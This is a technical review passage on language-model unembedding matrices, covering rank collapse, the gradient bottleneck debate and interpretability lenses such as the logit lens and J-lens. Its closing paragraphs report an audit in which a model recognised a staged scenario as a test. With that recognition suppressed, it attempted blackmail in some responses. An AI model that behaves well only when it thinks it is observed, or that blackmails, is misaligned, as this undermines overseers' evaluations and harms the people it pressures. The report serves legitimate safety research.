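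From these we can calculate the effective rank that the offset alone would produce, and compare it with the measured value for three of the untied models:

| Parameters | Width | Average cosine | Effective rank from the offset alone | Measured effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 64 | 0.91 | 55% of d | 49% of d |
| 28 million | 384 | 0.79 | 79% of d | 74% of d |
| 75 million | 768 | 0.66 | 88% of d | 85% of d |

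The offset could account for most of the missing rank in all three. In an untied model, the offset doesn't affect the predicted probabilities, apart from rounding errors. This would explain why a model can have a very low effective rank and still perform well. Recomputing the effective rank after subtracting the mean row would test this explanation without new training.

The same check would be useful for Pythia, whose weights are also untied. A large offset produces one singular value far above the rest. Godey and colleagues suspect that the dominant directions after the collapse reflect token frequency, which is consistent with the drift that Adam causes in rare tokens.

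### The matched 14-million-parameter models

Kulkarni and colleagues also trained an OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, except that the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer work in sequence, so the feed-forward part receives the result of the attention. In Pythia, the two parts work in parallel from the same input. Towards the end of training, Pythia-14M's loss rose and its effective rank dropped sharply, but neither happened in the OLMo model.

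This shows that a very narrow W isn't enough to cause a late decline. It can't show whether the collapse causes the decline, because both occurred in one model and neither in the other. The researchers conjecture that parallel attention might produce both. They also found that the largest singular value of W was much higher in Pythia-14M than in their own models.

A second OLMo model gives more direct evidence. It was trained on only 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32, and its effective rank fell well below that of the first OLMo model, but its loss never rose. A low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause a decline either. Two differences from Pythia weaken this evidence. The OLMo model's rank fell gradually, while Pythia's fell abruptly, and a sudden change in W might disturb the rest of the network in a way that a slow one doesn't. The OLMo model was also trained on far less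 text. Its 8 billion tokens amount to about 122,000 steps at a sequence length of 2,048, which is a long run, but a decline could still appear over 300 billion tokens.

### Quantisation, fine-tuning and larger models

Quantisation, which stores a trained model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, was the only setting in which low effective rank was consistently associated with harm. Among the 4-million-parameter models, loss after quantisation rose almost steadily as effective rank fell. Models trained with weak weight decay had done well before quantisation but became much worse after it. The relation was weaker at 28 million parameters and inconsistent at 75 million. Across the whole suite, effective rank and loss after quantisation had a statistically significant correlation of −0.21, controlling for training settings.

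The offset might explain this too. If every row shares a large component, the few values available after quantisation have to cover a wider range, which leaves less precision for the differences between tokens. This could matter only if W was quantised, and many implementations of GPTQ, the method Kulkarni and colleagues used, leave the output matrix at full precision. Weak weight decay may also make the model's other weights harder to round.

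Fine-tuning showed no comparable pattern. After further training on Python code or mathematical web pages, the best models often had a high effective rank, but many models with an equally high rank did much worse. The researchers also tested the fine-tuned models on the original corpus to see how much they had forgotten. The losses were very similar whatever the original effective rank, and the models with weak weight decay and the most collapsed matrices tended to be among the best.

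All of these models are small, and the evidence that rank doesn't matter is weakest at the largest size. With training settings controlled, the correlation between effective rank and loss was 0.02 at 4 million parameters, about −0.25 from 16 to 40 million and −0.48 at 75 million, where it was significant. There were only 18 models of each size, so the trend may be chance. The researchers suggest it could also arise because their batch sizes were too large for the small models more often than for the large ones. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on models with billions of parameters. The study is also observational, since the researchers changed training settings and recorded the effective rank instead of setting it directly.

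A more direct test would repeat the full training of Pythia-160M with several random seeds while preventing the spike. If the spike is an offset, subtracting the mean row from W after every step, as Stollenwerk and colleagues do to stabilise training, would remove it and otherwise affect only rounding errors. If the decline continued without the spike, that would refute the claim that the collapse causes the decline. If the decline disappeared, rounding error would be the likely cause. If the spike isn't an offset, preventing it would require capping the largest singular value, which changes what the model can output. Testing whether a collapse can harm a larger model would also require inducing one in a model wider than 1,000 dimensions and checking whether its loss rises.

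### How W compresses the learning signal

The second claim applies even to a cloud with a perfectly flat spectrum. Godey and Artzi argue that the main harm from a narrow W comes from what it does to gradients during training. Write the predicted probabilities $p_i$ and the correct-token indicators $y_i$ as vectors p and y. At one position in the text, the gradient of the loss with respect to the V logits, and the gradient that reaches the hidden state, are

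$$g=p-y,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h}=W^\top g$$

Now let P be the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of W:

$$P=W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top,\qquad g=Pg+(I-P)g,\qquad W^\top(I-P)g=0$$

The second part of g contributes nothing to the gradient for h, so no layer before W receives it. In the toy cloud at h = (1, 0.5), with B as the correct token, the split is:

| Token | Logit gradient | Part that reaches h | Blocked part |
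|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.621 | 0.654 | −0.033 |
| B | −0.772 | −0.738 | −0.033 |
| C | 0.019 | 0.042 | −0.023 |
| D | 0.132 | −0.013 | 0.144 |

Gradient descent lowers the logits of tokens with positive entries. Following the full gradient would lower D's logit, but following only the part that reaches h would raise it very slightly. D's logit is a fixed average of the other three, so no change in h can lower it on its own. The blocked part is only 15 per cent as long as the full gradient, because the toy cloud has two dimensions for four tokens.

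More gradient directions are lost over many contexts. A small training step changes the logits through h and through W. Each contribution has rank at most d, so the total change has rank at most 2d. Godey and Artzi prove that the logit gradient has rank close to V when most tokens are the only observed continuation of some context. In Pythia, the measured rank approached V as the batch grew. For Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 directions held 70 per cent of the gradient, but reconstructing 99.9 per cent of it took up to 30,000.

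They then measured the blocked part in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. It had 95 to 99 per cent of the length of the full gradient. This doesn't mean that only 1 to 5 per cent gets through. The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the visible part has between

$$\sqrt{1-0.99^2}\approx0.14\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{1-0.95^2}\approx0.31$$

of the full length. The cosines they report between the visible part and the full gradient, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, agree with this.

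The shape of W makes a loss of nearly this size unavoidable. If the model gives the correct token little probability and spreads the rest over many tokens, g is almost entirely a single entry of −1. The share of its squared length that survives is then that token's entry on the diagonal of P. The V diagonal entries add up to d whatever W contains, so the average share is d/V. For GPT-2 small this is 1.5 per cent of the squared length, or about 12 per cent of the length. For Llama 3 70B the figures are about 6 and 25 per cent. W could preserve more of the signal on real text if common tokens had larger diagonal entries, but this effect appears to be limited.

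The word "lost" can also mislead, because $W^\top g$ is the exact derivative of the loss with respect to h and so contains all the first-order information about how to improve h. The blocked part describes changes to the logits that no small change in h can produce. Godey and Artzi prove that this remains true for any output layer that takes a d-dimensional state as input, including the mixtures of softmaxes that get around the rank limit on outputs. They also found that moving the logits of a batch directly along g lowered its loss far more than moving them through h did. But moving the logits directly means adjusting every answer in the batch separately, which a network with shared weights can't do. Training experiments are needed to determine whether the compression slows learning.

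### Two-billion-parameter models with low-rank heads

Godey and Artzi trained eight models with the same six-layer transformer, 4,096 dimensions wide, and about 2 billion parameters each. They varied only the unembedding matrix, which they wrote as a product of a V × r and an r × 4,096 matrix. The rank r ranged from 32 to 4,096. Each model trained on about 11 billion tokens of educational web pages, with these results:

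| Head rank r | Average benchmark score | Perplexity on Lambada |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 41.4 | 407 |
| 128 | 44.9 | 73 |
| 512 | 47.7 | 43.3 |
| 1,024 | 48.5 | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 48.9 | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 49.4 | 37.3 |

Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and lower perplexity is better. The model with rank 4,096 reached the final loss of the model with rank 32 after 700 million tokens, about 16 times as fast. That figure compares the two extremes, and a rank of 32 is far below the width of even GPT-2 small, which is 768. Most of the gain came below a rank of about 1,000, which is also where the frozen models of Godey and colleagues began to perform worse. Above 1,000, the gains were small but continued up to 4,096.

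Unlike a comparison of wide and narrow models, the experiment holds the rest of the transformer fixed. But a head of rank 32 restricts both the gradient and the outputs to 32 dimensions, so the slower training could come from either restriction, or from the way the product of two matrices behaves during training.

### The repeated-symbol language

To rule out the limit on outputs, Godey and Artzi invented SpamLang, a language in which every sequence is one random symbol repeated 64 times. Two dimensions are enough to represent it, so a failure to learn it can't come from what W can express. They trained a transformer with 576 dimensions on 41 million tokens of SpamLang, using vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning got harder as the vocabulary grew, and no learning rate they tried worked with the largest vocabulary. Tying the weights made little difference.

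They argue that there was enough data, since each symbol in the largest vocabulary appeared about 300 times. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, objects that the 64 copies in a sequence are not independent examples. The number of separate sequences per symbol was only

$$\frac{41{,}000{,}000}{64\times131{,}072}\approx4.9$$

With 1,024 symbols, there were about 625 examples per symbol. The number of examples per symbol fell by the same factor as the vocabulary grew, so either change could explain the failure.

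Murugan showed the effect of repetition in a simpler task, in which a small linear model learned a fixed random pairing of symbols. With 128 training positions per symbol in both cases, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy when every position was an independent draw, but only 27 per cent when the positions came from two sequences of 64 copies each. A general copying rule cannot solve this task, whereas a transformer could in principle learn such a rule in SpamLang and apply it to symbols it has rarely seen. The result therefore shows that SpamLang confounds vocabulary size with the number of independent examples, but not that the shortage of examples caused the original failure. Repeating SpamLang with the same number of sequences per symbol at every vocabulary size would settle whether it did.

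### Murugan's causal test

Murugan points out that the blocked part of the gradient still trains W. The gradient for the matrix splits in the same way:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W}=g\,h^\top=(Pg)\,h^\top+\big((I-P)g\big)\,h^\top$$

and the second term is generally not zero. In the toy cloud, it moves D's token vector away from h, which lowers D's logit. The update to W therefore makes the correction that no change in h could make.

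Murugan trained a small model that predicts text byte by byte and removed the blocked part from the update to W, while leaving the gradient for h intact. The loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89, a larger increase than from any other change to this model. The blocked part therefore helps train W and is not destroyed for the model as a whole, although the layers before W still don't receive it.

The main test separates the two effects of a low-rank head. In the backward-only version, the model computes its logits with the full W and updates W as usual, but the gradient sent to the transformer passes through the best rank-r approximation of W. Murugan rescaled that gradient to its normal size and tuned the learning rate separately for each version. These are the average increases in loss over five random seeds:

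| Model | Rank kept | Backward only | Low-rank head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, width 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Bytes, width 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Bytes, width 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 8,192 tokens, width 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

In the larger model, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.017 to 0.101 for the backward-only increase and 0.155 to 0.204 for the increase with the low-rank head. The difference between the two increases is more certain than the backward-only increase. Without the seed that Murugan used to choose learning rates, the interval for the backward-only increase barely includes zero.

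A low-rank head therefore poorly measures the harm done by compressing the gradient, because much of the damage appears only when the forward computation changes too. The backward-only increase was about a third of the total at half rank in the larger model, but more than two-thirds at rank 4 in the byte model. A rank of 32 out of 4,096 is a far more severe restriction, so the gradient could account for a good part of the 16-fold difference in speed. These fractions aren't exact shares, because the low-rank head gets the correct gradient for the function it computes, while the backward-only model gets an incorrect one.

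The original claim is that the transformer would learn faster if it received directions that normally don't reach it. Both versions instead remove directions that normally do, so neither tests the claim directly. Murugan tried several ways of sending the missing signal to earlier layers, and none reliably beat ordinary training with a well-tuned learning rate. Godey and Artzi had also tried three remedies, and all slowed training.

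Murugan also increased the number of outputs from 256 to 4,096 by adding classes that were never correct, and the loss hardly changed. This is weak evidence against a bottleneck because the model soon learns to give such classes almost no probability. They then add almost nothing to the gradient, unlike the tokens of a larger natural vocabulary.

The study has a single author, who worked with OpenAI's Codex, and its largest model has 2.26 million parameters and was trained on 1.23 million tokens. Godey and Artzi's models have nearly 900 times as many parameters and were trained on about 9,000 times as much text. Compression was at least as strong in the small model, which had 85 tokens per dimension, compared with 12 in the 2-billion-parameter model with a full-rank head. But a restriction that matters little over 1,200 steps could matter more over a longer run, or the network could adapt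 to it.

### A deciding experiment at scale

The most useful next step would be to add the backward-only version to the 2-billion-parameter experiment, at every rank from 32 to 4,096 and with several seeds. Comparing its loss curves with those of the low-rank heads would show how much of the 16-fold difference appears when only the gradient changes. If the backward-only models trained almost as fast as the full-rank model, the original result would mostly come from the limit on outputs.

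To show that the compression harms ordinary models, an experiment must add signal instead of removing it. Under Murugan's proposed standard, the method must leave the model's predictions unchanged at any given weights, provide another route for the missing signal, and beat exact backpropagation across learning rates, seeds, tasks and model sizes. Its advantage should also grow with the severity of the compression. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a second pathway for both predictions and gradients, and predicts that this will reduce the bottleneck. Better results from such a model wouldn't settle the dispute, because the second pathway also changes what the model can predict.

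## Reading a model's internal states with the unembedding matrix

Every prediction a trained model makes passes through W, so researchers use W to work out how the model arrived at an output. At the last layer this takes simple arithmetic, with one complication from the normalisation. Applying W to earlier layers requires an assumption about their coordinates, and researchers disagree about how far that assumption holds.

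### Splitting a logit difference into contributions

The additions that each layer makes to the internal vector x come from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and from neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector multiplied by its current activation. The final x is therefore the sum of the input embedding and all these additions, $x=\sum_c x_c$. With the gain folded into W, the gap between two logits in a model with RMSNorm and no biases is

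$$z_a-z_b=(\tilde w_a-\tilde w_b)\cdot\hat h=\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\sum_c(\tilde w_a-\tilde w_b)\cdot x_c$$

If we hold RMS(x) fixed, each head or neuron has its own share of the gap. In the folded toy cloud, A is (2, 0) and B is (0, 1), so the difference between their vectors is (2, −1). Suppose that one head and one neuron act on an input embedding:

| Source | What it adds to x | Contribution to A's lead over B |
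|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | (0.4, 1.0) | −0.1 |
| Attention head | (1.8, −0.2) | 1.9 |
| Neuron | (−0.2, 1.2) | −0.8 |
| Total | (2.0, 2.0) | 1.0 |

The total has a root mean square of 2, so the head's share is (2 × 1.8 + 0.2)/2 = 1.9. The shares sum to 1.0, which is the difference between the toy network's logits for A (2) and B (1).

Dividing the difference between two logits among the model's components is better than dividing a single logit, because adding the same vector to every point in the cloud changes each component's share of a single logit but not its share of the difference.

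We can't use the shares to predict what happens when we remove a component. Based on the shares, removing the neuron should raise A's lead to 1.8, but the lead rises to 2.17 because x gets shorter and the normalisation scales up what remains. Removing the head should change the lead to −0.9, but if the neuron was active only because of what the head had written, the neuron becomes inactive too and the lead is −0.26.

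### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and W to the internal vector at an earlier layer ℓ:

$$p^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(x_\ell)\big)$$

In the toy network it gives a prediction after each addition:

| Stage | x | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | (0.4, 1.0) | 0.34 | 0.45 |
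| After the head | (2.2, 0.8) | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| After the neuron | (2.0, 2.0) | 0.62 | 0.23 |

The predictions read from an intermediate layer with the unembedding matrix are those the network would make if all later layers added nothing. The claim that they also describe what the earlier layers have computed is disputed.

The main objection is that later layers read x through their own weight matrices, so nothing in training requires a vector in the middle of the network to line up with the rows of W. A middle layer can store a concept along one direction, and a later layer can read it there and write along the direction of the matching token. W would then give nonsense for the middle layer, even though the information is present. (Rotating the whole network isn't the problem, since that turns W and the earlier vectors together.)

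LayerNorm's learned offset causes a separate problem, because it adds the same scores to every readout. In GPT-2 small, these fixed scores correlate at 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. In one test on that model, the median rank of the model's final prediction in the first layer's logit lens readout worsened from 43 to 910 when the fixed scores were subtracted. Part of the lens's apparent success in early layers therefore comes from favouring common tokens.

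### Learned translators

Belrose and others answered the main objection in 2023 with the tuned lens. It gives each layer a translator, consisting of a matrix $T_\ell$ and a constant vector $c_\ell$, and trains both so that the readout matches the model's final prediction:

$$p^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(T_\ell x_\ell+c_\ell)\big)$$

The tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens does, but this can make it worse at showing intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared the two on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required identifying Mars to reach the answer "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, with fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below them. The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38 per cent of the way through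 the model. A lens trained on final outputs can learn that certain early signals usually precede a colour, and then predict the colour before the model has computed it.

In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and without the constant vector its readouts were nearly the same as the logit lens's. Its better predictions there came from the constant, which doesn't depend on the input. So accurate prediction is a poor test of whether a lens shows what a layer contains.

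### Projecting weights into the vocabulary

In 2022, Dar and others applied the same multiplication to weights instead of internal vectors. A neuron's output vector has d entries, so multiplying it by W gives one score per token without running the model on any text. The highest scores show which tokens the neuron promotes. For neurons in the last layer, the scores give the direct effect on the logits up to the normalisation scale, but interpreting them for earlier layers depends on the same assumption as the logit lens.

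An online post extended the method to whole weight matrices. It took the matrix M that determines what an attention head copies and wrote it as a sum of simple patterns:

$$M=\sum_k\sigma_k\,a_kb_k^\top$$

The kth pattern takes the dot product of its input with $b_k$, scales it by $\sigma_k$ and writes the result along $a_k$. Multiplying $a_k$ by W often gave a list of related tokens. Each head in the model had only about 64 patterns, so one could look through them all.

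Readable lists are only weak evidence about what a head does. If two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise in M mixes their directions, so the individual lists are partly arbitrary. Latent semantic analysis also produces readable directions from word counts, without any network. But the neighbours of a random vector in GPT-2 medium were unrelated fragments, so a coherent list shows that the direction points to a region of related tokens. Deleting single patterns changed the scores of the matching tokens, but the network's output was surprisingly hard to change. The proposed explanation is that other layers do similar work.

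### Neurons that control confidence

Some neurons have almost no direct effect on any logit, although their output vectors are unusually long. Weight decay hasn't shrunk these vectors, so the neurons must do something useful. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, traced their effect to directions that W maps almost to zero. In GPT-2 small, the singular values of W drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th of 768, and the neurons write almost exclusively along the directions after that drop.

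They affect the output through the final normalisation. Split x into a part u that W can detect and a perpendicular part n that it can't. The normalised state always has length √d, so for RMSNorm

$$z\approx\frac{\sqrt d\;\tilde Wu}{\sqrt{\|u\|^2+\|n\|^2}}$$

A longer n shrinks every logit by the same factor, which makes the model less confident without changing the order of the tokens. In the toy cloud, if every token has a third coordinate of zero and x is (2, 2, 2), the logits are still 2, 1, −1.5 and 0.45. If a neuron then adds 4 to x's third coordinate, the root mean square rises from 2 to 3.83, all four logits shrink to 52 per cent of their size, and A's probability falls from 0.62 to 0.45. This neuron's entries in the table of contributions would still be zero for every pair of tokens.

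To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it at its original value. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six of the confidence neurons it removed much, and in some cases most, of the effect on loss. They found similar neurons in Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and two Pythia models.

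The largest effect came from repeated text, where a model can predict the second copy with great confidence. They repeated 100-token passages and capped a neuron's activation at its average from the first copy. For one neuron in GPT-2 small, this cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 per cent. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right and prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. Capping two other neurons of this kind slightly increased the entropy, so not all of them lower confidence in repeated text.

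Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change confidence by directly shifting the logits along the direction of log token frequency, so ordinary attribution can detect them. One in Pythia-410M brings the prediction closer to the overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect and suggests that the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

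Gurnee and colleagues found that including the last layer in their method sometimes added noise to the readouts. They suggest that this layer mainly calibrates predictions, which fits the idea that it adjusts confidence.

### Weak directions and attention

Directions that contribute little to W's output can matter in earlier layers too. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, divided the singular directions of W in the Llama 2 models into 20 equal bands, from strongest to weakest, and removed bands from the internal vectors. Each band has 256 directions in the 13-billion-parameter model. When he filtered the output of the feed-forward part of layer 3, the loss stayed high until he restored the weakest band.

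The explanation involves the marker at the start of every text. An attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when it has nothing useful to copy, and heads usually put the excess on this marker. In layer 3, the model writes a very long vector at the marker's position, almost entirely within the weakest band, so heads can attend to the marker and copy little that affects the next token. The last few layers erase this vector.

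Cancedda checked this by swapping the weakest components between texts at the same position. The marker's vector is the same in every text, so the swap changed the vectors at every position except the marker's, and the weakest band no longer had an unusual effect on the loss. When he filtered only the marker's vector, the unusual effect returned.

When he kept the weakest band and removed another quarter of the directions after layer 12, the average loss rose from 2.47 to 2.74. This raises perplexity by about 31 per cent, so the model was using those directions too, although he describes the increase as small. The logit lens barely detects the weakest band, so it is a poor guide to which parts of an internal vector the model needs.

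### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different correction for earlier layers. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, asks how a small change to the vector at layer ℓ would change the final vectors at the same position and all later ones. For a single text, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian answers this question. They averaged it over positions and 1,000 text sequences, then applied the normalisation and W as usual:

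$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right]\ (t'\ge t),\qquad p^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell x_\ell)\big)$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ in the J-lens with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens isn't trained to predict the model's output, so it is less able to predict the answer from early layers.

The J-lens moves the whole token cloud back to an earlier layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes token i's vector at layer ℓ as

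$$v_i=J_\ell^\top\tilde w_i$$

and explains that, on average over contexts, a small step along $v_i$ raises the token's score faster than an equal step in any other direction. If later layers of the toy network exchanged the two coordinates, for instance, A's vector would move from (2, 0) to (0, 2) and B's from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The logit lens would read an earlier vector of (0, 1) as B, but the J-lens would correctly read it as A.

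Since the new cloud is a linear image of the old one, a token whose vector is a weighted average of others in W is the same weighted average in the J-lens. A token strictly inside the hull therefore can't have the highest J-lens score on its own either. Shifting every row of W by the same vector doesn't change the readout, but it does change the vectors $v_i$, which affects any experiment that adds them to the model. Repeating such experiments with W centred would show how much they depend on the common offset.

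Averaging also loses accuracy, although it gives a single matrix that works for any input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, changed how the gradient is calculated so that the Jacobian for a single input nearly reproduces the model's prediction for that input, but this requires a separate matrix for each input.

### Swapping concepts

The strongest evidence for the J-lens comes from changing the vectors it identifies. To swap a source token s for a target token t, Gurnee and colleagues put their vectors into a matrix $V=[v_s\ v_t]$, read off two coordinates, and exchange them:

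$$c=V^\dagger x,\qquad x'=x+V(\sigma(c)-c)$$

Here † is the pseudo-inverse and σ exchanges the two entries of c. Everything in x perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such replacements produced the answer that fits the new word 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

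The vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent, which suggests that the model uses the concept to compute the answer.

They also estimated each concept without the J-lens, by averaging internal vectors from prompts that implied it. They then approximated this estimate with a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and tested the two parts separately on 90 prompts:

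| What they swapped | Answer matches the new concept |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two tokens | 60% |
| Part of the estimate that J-lens vectors capture | 61% |
| Remainder of the estimate | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

This is good evidence that a small part of the internal vector produces most of the effect. The last row suggests that even the rest of the vector works mainly by changing J-lens coordinates in later layers.

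The swaps are less reliable when the same one has to work for different kinds of question. Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps such as France for China with prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and ran similar tests for months, animals and numbers. Only 76 of 192 swaps gave the right answer, rising to 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were weakly present in the J-lens before the swap. Adding or exchanging J-lens vectors also uses a vector for reading a state as a direction for changing it, which dual steering is meant to correct.

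Gurnee and colleagues interpret the findings as evidence of a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many brain processes can use. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that some intermediate results are encoded along directions related to tokens and that later layers use them. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, accepts this conclusion but takes no position on the comparison with the brain.

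### Comparisons and replications

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens found the concepts most reliably in all six sets, but it was only modestly better than the logit lens in two. On the prompts that needed several steps, removing the J-lens's directions changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

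The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens seems to come largely from including later positions. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in these tests. This makes sense because a concept such as "basketball" may be useful several words before the model writes it.

The review's author replicated the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But on some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the "spider contains 8" explanation is harder to rule out for those prompts.

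In a test on GPT-2, the logit lens was better than the J-lens at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worse at this task. The J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is more surprising because it takes later positions into account. The test used at most 150 text sequences, but the original J-lens worked with as few as 10. Neither measure tests for unstated intermediate concepts, and small models may have few of them. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the effect depends on model size.

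### What a readout shows without an intervention

At the final layer, W determines the probabilities exactly, and the split of a logit difference is exact for a fixed normalisation scale, so neither needs an experiment to establish it. At an earlier layer, a high logit lens score shows only that x points towards the token's vector. A high J-lens score shows that x lies along a direction that, on average, makes the token more likely now or later. Neither score shows that the model uses this information on that particular input.

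Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this difference by giving Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or detect a switch to another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The readouts were similar in all four tasks, and only the swap showed which tasks depended on them.

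A token's absence from the readout is not good evidence that the concept is absent from the model. The vocabulary may have no single token for the concept, which is why Sonnet 4.5's recognition of an opportunity for blackmail appeared only as "black". In the first third of the model, the J-lens shows almost nothing readable, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the content is absent or the method fails to find it. The J-lens vectors active at any one time also account for less than 10 per cent of the variance of the internal vectors.

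Readouts are still useful for deciding what to test. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the J-lens to describe directions inside a model, by ranking tokens against each direction and by approximating the direction with a few J-lens vectors. In audits of model behaviour, the J-lens readout included words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 read a staged scenario that gave it a motive for blackmail. When Gurnee and colleagues removed a set of such directions, the share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 responses. The readout suggested that the model recognised the test, and the intervention showed that this recognition affected its behaviour.
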